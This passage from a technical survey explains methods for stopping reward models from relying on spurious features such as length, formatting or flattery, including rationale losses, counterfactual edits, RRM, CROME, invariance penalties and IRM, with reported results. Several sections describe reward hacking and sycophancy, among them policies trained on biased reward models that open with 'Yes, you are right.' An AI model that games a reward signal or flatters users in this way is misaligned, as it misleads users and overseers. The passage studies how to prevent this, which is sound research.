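- reason loss: −log σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B))
- consistency loss: (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²
- ratio loss: max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − c).

The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the reason part alone. The consistency loss excludes other evidence by pushing everything outside the reason to score the same for both behaviours. The ratio loss stops the reason part from taking over the whole reward, where c is the largest share allowed and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A looser version requires only that the reason part differ more between the two behaviours than the rest does, which suits comparisons where several reasons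 are plausible.

If accuracy lay along the direction of the reason and length were perpendicular to it, the consistency loss would be b² and the result would again be a = 2, b = 0. The formulas don't guarantee this arrangement. The language model fixes the direction of "the cube is larger" without any image of a cube, and training determines which properties of the behaviour point in that direction. If the larger cube were red in every pair, redness could end up pointing in that direction and satisfy all three losses.

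The experiment avoids this problem by using several tasks. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The reason for the preferences was the same in both tasks, so redness alone could not explain both sets. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the preferred behaviour higher. Some models received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, and others received camera images.

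| Training method | Pick up, numbers, 2 tasks | Place, numbers, 2 tasks | Pick up, images, 2 tasks | Pick up, images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, one task at a time | 54% | 83% | 17% | 17% |
| Preferences only, tasks together | 60% | 82% | 17% | 53% |
| Reason as an additional score | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82% | 94% | 71% | 96% |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63% | 81% | 43% | 96% |

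Before the swap, nearly all of these models scored above 80%, and those given numbers scored at least 94%. The strict version did not always do best. With numbers and four tasks, it fell to 77% on picking up, and on pulling the cube it scored 86%, while a model trained without reasons scored 91%.

The most informative result comes from removing the consistency loss. With two tasks and numerical inputs, this lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87% to 73%, close to the 71% reached without any reasons. In this setting, telling the model what mattered helped little unless it was also trained to ignore the rest.

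The reasons also made additional comparisons useful. Increasing the number of pairs per task from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the strict version from 82% to 91% on picking up, but barely improved the other methods. The strict version still reached 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason.

A program, rather than people, generated the preferences in this experiment. It attached the reason "the cube is larger" to every one, and the task description already mentioned the larger cube. Hwang and colleagues also tried sixteen paraphrases of the reason, which improved the result slightly. In another set of tasks, they drew varied reasons at random from the components of the true reward, favouring those that had contributed most to the preference. There the looser version reached 79% and 90% after a swap of background colours, against 23% and 11% for preferences alone. These tasks were a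 fairer test, but every reason still named part of the true reward. The experiments show that a good reason can stop a model from relying on a feature nobody mentioned. We can learn little from them about annotators who cannot give a good reason, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or costly.

### When the reason is a plausible story

Suppose the annotators in the accuracy-and-length example chose the longer answers but say they chose the more accurate ones. The longer answer in each original pair is also more accurate, so their explanation describes the answers correctly even though it isn't how they chose. The false explanation does no harm in this case, because swapping the lengths still gives a = 2, b = 0, which is what the developer wanted.

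A stated reason does harm when it is false about the answers. For example, an annotator might prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers because it sounds authoritative, but write "more accurate" as the reason. A neural reward model has no independent measure of accuracy and has to learn what the word refers to from pairs like this one. The reason loss then requires the "accuracy" direction to separate two answers that differ only in length, so length becomes part of that direction. The consistency loss cannot remove length from it, because that loss acts only on what lies outside the stated reason. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people could write such reasons sincerely, but they don't show how often annotators do.

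Training on rationales may also make a model's errors more convincing. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained a classifier on the highlighted film reviews and had it pick the three sentences that best supported each verdict. For correctly classified reviews, human judges preferred its sentences 43% of the time, preferred those of a similar classifier trained without rationales 20% of the time, and rated the two equal otherwise. On reviews that both classifiers got wrong, the one trained on rationales tended to pick sentences supporting the wrong verdict, while the other more often picked sentences supporting the right one. This evidence is weak because there were few such reviews.

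Asking other people to check annotators' reasons can catch careless ones, but not plausible ones that are false. For example, the annotators whose explanations Sarumi and colleagues used had also judged whether each explanation plausibly supported its label. When an annotator says they chose an answer because it was "more accurate", a better check is to change the answer's length without changing its facts and ask them to choose again.

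## Counterfactual augmentation of training examples

A *counterfactual edit* is a copy of an example with one feature changed and the rest left as it was, such as an answer whose length has changed but whose facts have not. These copies are useful for training as well as for checking an annotator's reasons. Adding them to the training data, known as *counterfactual augmentation*, suits tacit judgment because editors only have to know how to make an edit that changes the label, and need not describe what they leave alone.

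### Two kinds of edit

An editor can change something relevant, which also changes the label, or something irrelevant, which leaves the label the same. In the accuracy-and-length example, the better answer is one unit ahead on both features, so we can infer only that a + b = 2.

Suppose an editor lowers the accuracy of the better answer by two units, replacing true statements with false ones of the same length. The edited answer is now one unit less accurate than the other answer but still one unit longer, and 88% of annotators prefer the other answer. The edited pair gives a − b = 2, so a = 2 and b = 0.

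The editor could instead pad the worse answer with two hundred words that add no facts. The better answer is then shorter but still preferred, which again gives a − b = 2, as swapping the lengths did in Peng and colleagues' method. A model whose scores never change with such padding is *counterfactually invariant* to length.

The two edits stop being equivalent once there is a third feature. Suppose the better answers also have one more unit of bullet points, with weight c, so that a + b + c = 2. Padding gives a − b + c = 2, so b = 0, but only the sum of a and c is fixed, and the model can still reward bullet points. Lowering accuracy gives a − b − c = 2, so a = 2 and b + c = 0. If training starts with all weights at zero, b and c receive the same updates here, so both end at zero. Editing a relevant feature can therefore exclude irrelevant features that nobody named, whereas editing an irrelevant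 one excludes only that feature.

### Revising film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had online workers make the first kind of edit. The workers had to reverse the verdict of a film review, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and others put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. This produced 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

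The researchers then compared several classifiers, including a simple one that gives every word a weight and BERT, the 2018 language model.

| Training reviews | Simple model, original reviews | Simple model, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
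| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

When trained only on original reviews, the simple model did no better than guessing on revised ones, and doubling the number of originals hardly helped. Training on both sets fixed most of this but lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by one or two points. It also helped on other kinds of text. Compared with the same number of original reviews, the combined set raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets. Across five models and three such tests, the combined set gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

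A simple model trained on the original reviews gave "horror" a negative weight and "romantic" a positive one. The workers left such words alone, so each appeared in both a favourable and an unfavourable version of the same review. They did not have to say, or even think, that a film's genre should not count. When a model is trained on both versions, raising the weight of "horror" raises both scores, which helps with one version and hurts equally with the other. The contrast copies that Zaidan and colleagues made by deleting highlighted phrases do not constrain the weights of the remaining words in this way.

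But a passage that an editor leaves untouched may still be relevant, because the editor can stop once the changes are enough to reverse the verdict. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the workers' changes overlapped by only about 26% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. There were evidently many ways to reverse a verdict, and each worker left alone much of what the other changed.

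### Relevant features that editors leave alone

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on these pairs and tested it on pairs from other kinds of text. One training set had 8,300 examples, consisting of 1,700 originals and their edits. RoBERTa did better with this set than with the originals alone, but no better than with 8,300 ordinary examples. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. The researchers assume that editing an example takes as long as writing a new one. If so, collecting edits had no advantage over collecting new examples as training data.

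In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) prove that a linear model cannot distinguish a relevant feature that editors never change from a spurious one. If the edits cover too few of the relevant features, the model can perform worse than one trained without edits.

The three-feature example shows the same thing if c is the weight on clarity instead of bullet points. Suppose annotators do care about clarity, with true weights of 1.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for clarity and 0 for length. An editor again lowers accuracy by two units and leaves clarity alone. A developer who records only that the preference flipped, and treats the new label as equally firm, gets a = 2 and no weight on clarity. It would be better to ask annotators again, which would reveal that only 73% of them prefer the rival. The equations then give a = 1.5 and b + c =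 0.5, but training splits the 0.5 evenly between clarity and length.

To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words, changing a number or adding a negation. They trained one model on 700 originals with 700 insertion edits and another on the same number of ordinary examples. The insertion edits raised accuracy on other insertions from 75% to 79%, but lowered it on changed numbers from 74% to 66% and on negations from 69% to 55%. Training on some types did improve accuracy on others. On a set of yes-or-no questions, for example, training on word replacements raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61% to 71%. With the number of examples fixed, including more types of edit also gave better results on new kinds of text.

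The edits also strengthened some of the correlations they should have broken. Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so "not" predicted contradiction even better in the edited data than in the originals. On test sentences where a negation did not signal a contradiction, a model trained on the edits scored 56%, against 63% for one trained on ordinary examples. Asking for small changes may encourage edits like these. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model make larger, more natural changes to reviews, and in some settings these worked better than edits by people.

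### Pairing answers with the wrong question

Reward models invite a cheaper kind of edit, which changes the question and leaves the answers alone. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, take each prompt with its own two responses and borrow four more from two other prompts. Six responses make fifteen pairs, which the researchers label by rule:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original preference stands.
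- If only one belongs, it wins.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

This balances features such as length without anyone naming them. In the accuracy-and-length example, the winning response to one prompt sometimes beats a shorter response to another, but the losing response beats a longer one just as often. Nobody has to judge the new pairs. But under the second rule, if a prompt asks for something harmful and the rejected response supplies it, that response still beats a harmless one on another subject.

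Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 preference pairs. They kept the new pairs that an ordinary reward model had misjudged by a wide margin, for a total of 2.4 million. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters, down from 2,416. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%, and its uncorrected win rate rose from 41% to 43%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective.

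The ties contributed little to this benefit. Without them, the length-corrected win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the score on another chat test was slightly higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from pairs in which one response was on the wrong subject. Those pairs train a reward model to use the question, but they don't help it choose between two relevant answers.

### Listing only what matters

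Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties of this sort with edits to what matters. Their method, CROME, has a language model do the work of the human editors:

1. The language model reads a question with a preferred and a rejected answer, and lists five attributes that should determine quality. For a question asking for a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
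2. For each attribute, it writes a better version of the rejected answer and a worse version of the preferred one, trying to change nothing else. An improved version should beat its original, and a worsened version should lose to it. The language model also checks its own edits.
3. The researchers take pairs of answers, both original and edited, and put them under an unrelated question as ties. Two answers about a seventeenth-century comedy, for example, appear under a question about computer cables.
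4. They discard new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges well, and train on the rest together with the original data.

Training minimizes

L = −Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where the first sum covers pairs with a winner, the second covers ties, and d is the difference between the scores of two tied answers. The second part is smallest when d = 0. The researchers set λ to 1.

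Augmentation expanded the training set from about 60,000 preference pairs to about three and a half times as many. The table compares reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The rewording test uses RewardBench items with changes that should not matter, such as typos and paraphrases.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
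| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Rewording test | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Items where the correct answer is shorter | 65.3% | 68.6% | 83.1% |
| Policy's length-corrected win rate | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| Policy's average response length (characters) | 3,572 | 3,774 | 3,445 |

More data does not explain the difference, because RRM did no better on RewardBench with 50% more examples. However, RRM did better than CROME on difficult chat questions, 69% to 66%, when the reward models scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

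### Do the ties cover everything else?

Srivastava and colleagues claim that a developer only needs to identify what matters, without knowing which spurious features a reward model might use. Edits to a quality such as accuracy may also change other features, and their example is length changing along with clarity. The ties are meant to cancel these side effects.

In the accuracy-and-length example, the argument runs as follows. Two answers differ by one unit of accuracy and one of length. Under an unrelated question neither answer is accurate, so only the difference in length remains, and the tie requires b = 0. This works if length adds the same amount to the score whatever the question. But a neural network could also learn

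reward = relevance × (a × accuracy + b × length),

where relevance is 1 for an answer on the right subject and 0 otherwise. Both answers then score zero under the unrelated question, whatever a and b are. The tie is satisfied, and the original pairs still fix only a + b = 2. Srivastava and colleagues come close to saying this themselves. If a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, they write, the ties will make it reward them only when the content is relevant. That still leaves bullet points counting in every case a user cares about.

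The researchers' own comparison of different kinds of ties supports the objection. Edits without any ties improved on RRM by 9.2 points on the rewording test, which measures invariance. Adding ties under unrelated questions reduced the gain to 8.1. The gain rose to 12.5 with a different kind of tie, in which the language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but kept the rejected answer's style, and the researchers labelled the two as equally good. On RewardBench, ties under unrelated questions did best, with a gain of 5.4 points against 3.5 without ties. These ties therefore made the reward model more accurate, but most of the improvement on the rewording test came from edits to the qualities that matter.

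The evidence on length is mixed. CROME's reward model chose correctly 83% of the time when the correct answer was shorter, so most of its choices did not depend on length. Yet the policy trained on it wrote responses only 4% shorter than the policy from ordinary training. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, produced responses of 1,866 characters. Its policy had a much lower length-corrected win rate, 41.5%, so its shorter responses were not better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out that ODIN can separate length from quality because developers specify length as the feature to separate. Still, for a developer who specifically wants length not to count, naming it worked far more reliably than relying on the ties.

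### Edits that change several things

CROME depends on the language model changing one attribute at a time, which is hard to do in prose. In the global-warming example, the language model made the rejected answer more accurate by explaining how each cause leads to warming, but this also lengthened the two descriptions from about 50 words to nearly 90. If an edit adds one unit of accuracy and one of length, the new pair gives a + b = 2 again and is no more informative than the original.

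Other edits have the opposite effect. To make the preferred answer less concise, the language model filled it with repetition, so the longer answer was labelled as worse. This probably helps with length bias, but it also makes CROME a poor test of the claim that nobody has to name spurious features, because "conciseness" is almost a name for length. "Format" was also on the list, although the researchers elsewhere give formatting as a typical spurious feature. The language model was right to include it here, because the user had asked for a table.

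A more serious problem arises if the language model shares the annotators' bias. Suppose it treats longer answers as more accurate. It will then lengthen an answer to improve its accuracy, and approve the result when it checks its own work. The reward model receives a new pair in which the longer answer wins, supposedly because it is more accurate. The augmentation process thus automatically produces the same plausible but false rationale for every example.

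Srivastava and colleagues report three results that bear on this worry. With a weaker language model, the gains were smaller and the reward model scored 85.2% on RewardBench. Replacing the list of attributes with five that are usually spurious, including emoji and length, made the reward model significantly worse, so the method depends on a good list. But the finished reward model scored 87.9%, while the language model that wrote the edits scored 85.0% when it judged the same answers directly, so CROME does more than copy the language model's verdicts. The higher average does not rule out a shared bias, because a reward model can do well overall and still fail badly on particular features. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one designed to exploit a known weakness, and found severe failures on some of the 13 patterns tested.

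Newer methods restrict what the language model may do. *DynaCF* (2026) alters surface features with fixed rules instead of free rewriting, and discards copies that stray too far from the original. In mathematics and code, the numbers must stay the same. These rules cannot introduce a language model's idea of accuracy, but they cover only the surface features that their writers thought of. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the language model changes exactly one relevant fact in a prompt, then records whether each grading criterion still applies unchanged. A person could check those records for mistakes much more easily than a rewritten answer.

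## Invariance penalties across groups and environments

A developer who can measure an irrelevant feature does not need edited answers to exclude it. The exclusion can instead become a term in the training objective:

training loss = prediction error + λ × (dependence of the output on the feature).

The number λ sets how much fit the developer will give up for invariance. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues has this form, but someone has to mark the irrelevant inputs in each example. Other penalties compare whole groups of examples, and some work without anyone having to name the feature.

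### Counterfactual invariance

The formal version of the goal comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

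When both versions of an input exist, training can require the model to give equal outputs for them, as researchers do with prompts that differ only in a misleading cue. Usually only one version exists, so Veitch and colleagues work out what pattern an invariant model must produce in ordinary data and penalise departures from it.

The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Shoppers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. With a film review and its star rating, the writer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so the label causes the text.

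Take the film reviews, and let Z be the genre. Among reviews with the same rating, predictions should have the same distribution in every genre. This requirement is *conditional* on the rating because fans of romantic comedies may rate films generously, in which case a good model will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, even if it ignores genre completely. When the text causes the label, and some outside factor links the label to Z, the requirement is *marginal*, meaning that predictions should have the same distribution for every value of Z, without grouping examples by label. If the link comes instead from how examples were selected, the conditional requirement applies again, provided Z gives no useful information about the label.

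### Measuring the gap between two sets of scores

To turn these demands into penalties, Veitch and colleagues use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It takes two sets of scores, P and Q, and looks for the smooth function h whose average differs most between them:

MMD(P, Q) = max over h of |average of h(s) in P − average of h(t) in Q|.

The size of h is limited, since otherwise the gap could grow without bound. In practice a program computes MMD from a similarity function such as k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)²/2):

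MMD² = average k(s, s′) within P + average k(t, t′) within Q − 2 × average k(s, t) between them.

If every short answer scores 0 and every long one scores 1, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.79. MMD² is zero when the two distributions are the same. The marginal penalty is the MMD between scores at Z = 0 and scores at Z = 1. The conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs computed separately for each label.

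A variant of the accuracy-and-length example shows how much the choice between conditional and marginal penalties matters. Each pair contains an accurate answer, which annotators choose, and an inaccurate one. One answer is long and the other short, and the accurate answer is the long one in 80% of pairs. The model's score adds a for accuracy and b for length. Among chosen answers, long ones score a + b and short ones score a, so the conditional penalty is zero only if b = 0. Across all answers, long ones average 0.8a + b and short ones 0.2a. Making these averages equal requires b = −0.6a, so the marginal penalty pushes the model towards marking answers down for length. Equal averages are not enough to bring that penalty to zero, which happens only when a = b = 0 and every answer gets the same score.

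Neither penalty works in the original example, where the better answer was always longer. The conditional penalty would have no short chosen answers to compare, and the marginal penalty would require a + b = 0.

The marginal penalty seems to fit here because annotators read answers before choosing between them, so the text causes the label. But the theory assumes that the relevant parts of the text are statistically independent of Z. That assumption fails if careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure then discards more information than it should.

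Their experiments confirm that a mismatched penalty can do harm. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the spelling carried a spurious signal about the rating, and then reversed the signal. The conditional penalty, which suited these data, reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, with a large loss of accuracy. In another experiment, a model predicted whether a reviewed product was tagged as clothing, and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to the swap.

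Even a well-chosen penalty compares score distributions, not individual answers. A reward model could give long answers +1 and short answers −1 on half of all prompts, and do the reverse on the other half. Long and short answers would then have identical score distributions, so the marginal penalty would be zero, even though changing an answer's length would always change its score.

### Dividing the data instead of naming the feature

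Someone has to think of Z before anyone can measure it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the developer divide the training data into *environments*, such as photographs from different countries. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. By dividing the data, the developer in effect tells the algorithm that these sets differ in ways that should not matter, without naming the feature to exclude.

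Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier w on top of it that is the best possible one in every environment at once:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. If Φ includes grass, the best weight on grass differs between the two countries, so no single w is best in both. Because this condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version uses a penalty:

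Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself and w only rescales it. The penalty is positive whenever scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test and IRM reached 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% of a model trained on grey digits. The researchers did not tell the algorithm which feature to ignore, but they had built the environments to differ in how well colour predicted the label.

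### Protecting the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also start from a division of the data, but they minimize the error of whichever group does worst:

minimize over θ the largest of R₁(θ), …, R_m(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and R_g for the average error in group g. This method, group distributionally robust optimization, would not have helped with the two environments of coloured digits. However the algorithm weights them, colour is right at least 80% of the time and shape only 75%. The groups have to isolate the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore make one group for each combination of label and suspected feature, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The algorithm sees only group numbers, but somebody must suspect the background and record it for every training image.

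They used three tasks, each with a spurious feature: telling waterbirds from landbirds (background), telling blond from dark hair (gender), and judging whether one sentence contradicts another (negation words). The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
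| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst group, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The new objective alone did little for two of the tasks. A large network can memorise every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves no training error to reduce in any group. Stopping training early prevents this. Combining the objective with early stopping lowered average accuracy by between one and three points.

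### How many environments it takes

Dividing the data into environments spares the developer from naming the features a model should ignore, but the number of those features still matters. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others vary by environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on the varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have lower training error than the best invariant one. The coloured digits needed only two environments because only colour varied. Text has an enormous number of varying features, and few developers have thousands of environments.

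Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for the non-linear case. Some predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on the training data, but has almost zero accuracy once the varying correlations reverse. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor will stay accurate when those correlations change.

Practical tests were also discouraging. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, implemented nine algorithms and compared them on seven datasets. Careful ordinary training matched the state of the art on all seven. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. When the validation data share the spurious feature, choosing λ is as difficult as choosing the settings for the gradient penalty was.

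### Why some outside information is necessary

Several algorithms try to do without human input by inferring the environments, for instance from the mistakes of a first model. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this cannot work in general. Their example uses coloured digits again, with two accounts of where the labels come from:

- Shape determines the label, with 25% noise. Colour then copies the label, correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
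- Colour determines the label, with 15% noise. Shape then copies the label, correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The two accounts give identical data when pooled in equal parts. Shape and colour both match the label in 64% of examples, only shape does in 11%, only colour in 21%, and neither in 4%. No algorithm can determine from these data which feature to ignore. The theorem extends this result to any pooled data in which spurious features are associated with the label, because a different set of features could be invariant and produce the same distribution.

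Lin and colleagues built both datasets and reversed the spurious correlation in the test.

| Method | Receives the environments? | Accuracy when shape is relevant | Accuracy when colour is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from a first model's failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Inferring environments from a first model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

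The method that infers environments does well in one case because it assumes that the first model relied on the spurious feature. That assumption is also a human judgment about relevance, though an implicit one.

A full division of the examples is not always necessary. The paper's own method, ZIN, uses any additional variable recorded with each example, such as time, place or a human annotation. It uses that variable to find the division that makes the invariance penalty largest, and trains the model to keep the penalty small. This works only if the variable carries no further information about the label once the relevant features are known. Also, for every spurious feature, some division by the variable must change how that feature relates to the label.

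In one test, a model had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN received no gender labels, only annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its accuracy in the worst test condition was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ordinary training, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given gender labels, reached 75.0%. People can therefore help exclude a feature by annotating other things that vary with it. However, an annotator's written reason for a label would not qualify, because it depends on the label and so breaks the first condition.

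### Asking what else was going on

Explanations of that kind can still be used to group training examples. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) showed online workers labelled examples and asked what unrecorded circumstances might explain each one. They converted the free-text replies into numbers, so that similar explanations had similar values. They then trained a model to avoid high error on any sizeable set of examples with similar inputs and explanations. The model doesn't take the explanations as input, so nobody has to supply them when the model is used.

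In the first test, 10% of the training digits were rotated and 10% were partly hidden, while every test digit was upside down. The question was "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the replies to this question, and 52% when the researchers supplied the true transformations. Shuffling the replies between images lowered accuracy to 42%, so the gain depended on their content.

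The second test comes closer to tacit judgment. A model predicted whether a police stop in New York had led to an arrest. Most training stops were in Manhattan and all test stops were in Brooklyn, so the unrecorded circumstance was location. Workers read the officers' observations and the outcome, then said what factors had led to that outcome. They wrote about racism or drug dealing, and the researchers did not expect them to guess the location. Accuracy still rose from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half the gain from using the true locations.

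It is unclear how much the workers contributed. The officers' observations alone identified the borough 61.3% of the time. Adding the workers' words raised this to 64.8%, but adding the arrest outcome instead raised it to 65.9%. Since the workers knew the outcome, their words may have added little information about location beyond the outcome itself. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed once the unrecorded circumstances are known, and that similar explanations indicate similar circumstances.

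### Penalties in reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the MMD penalty to preference pairs. The developer names a feature, measures it in every response and sorts the responses into bins, for example by length. Training minimizes

−Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where the second sum covers all pairs of bins. This is the marginal penalty. In a conditional variant, the researchers compare bins separately among chosen and among rejected responses. CROME needs a list of what matters, whereas this method, *causal reward modelling*, needs the name of something that does not.

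The clearest result is on flattery. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of training pairs, and of the rejected response in the rest. They trained policies on the resulting reward models and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 were sycophantic on 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%. The marginal penalty may have done less because the data have the same pattern as in the 80% calculation above, where only a constant score fully satisfies that penalty.

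The ranking changed on other tests. On a measure of demographic discrimination, where lower is better, the ordinary reward model scored 0.121, the conditional penalty 0.084 and the marginal penalty 0.058. On film reviews that mentioned acting, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias from 20.9 to 7.7 but lowered accuracy from 72% to 61%. The marginal penalty reduced the bias only to 13.2 but raised accuracy to 86%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, so a developer has to try both penalties.

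Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise several features together. In their method, PRISM, a program counts characters and measures how varied the vocabulary is, and the language model GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. Training minimizes

−(1/N) Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, feature j)².

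K is close to 1 when two responses are alike in the listed features and close to 0 when they differ, so the first term requires a wider score gap when those features cannot explain the choice. The extra gap is tiny because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. The second term penalises any correlation between scores and a listed feature. It is a weaker form of the marginal demand, and in the 80% example it would also push b towards −0.6a.

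PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best rival of that size. On RM-Bench, a test built around misleading style, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But on the hardest pairs in that test it chose correctly 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, while another model reached 53.0%. Removing the overall correlation with a feature evidently does not stop style from determining the choice in individual cases. The list of features is also questionable, because GPT-4o's ratings included helpfulness, which most developers would want a reward to track.

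### Features that annotators share

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to separate relevant from spurious features before training the reward model. One network compresses each text into a short list of numbers, and another reconstructs the text from them. Training makes one block of the numbers independent of a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, such as the presence of a flattering phrase, and the reward model sees only that block. The researchers prove that, with ideal training, the block keeps everything that is independent of the stand-in, provided that the stand-in takes at least two values and affects the spurious features strongly enough. The guarantee therefore does not cover accuracy if the stand-in is length and accurate answers tend to be longer.

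In tests with varying amounts of flattery, the method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for causal reward modelling and 47% for ordinary training. When the spurious feature was whether a shoe review discussed colour or size, the lowest accuracies were 60%, 34% and 31%. Guessing would give about 50%, so in its worst cases the method did better than chance but was not very accurate.

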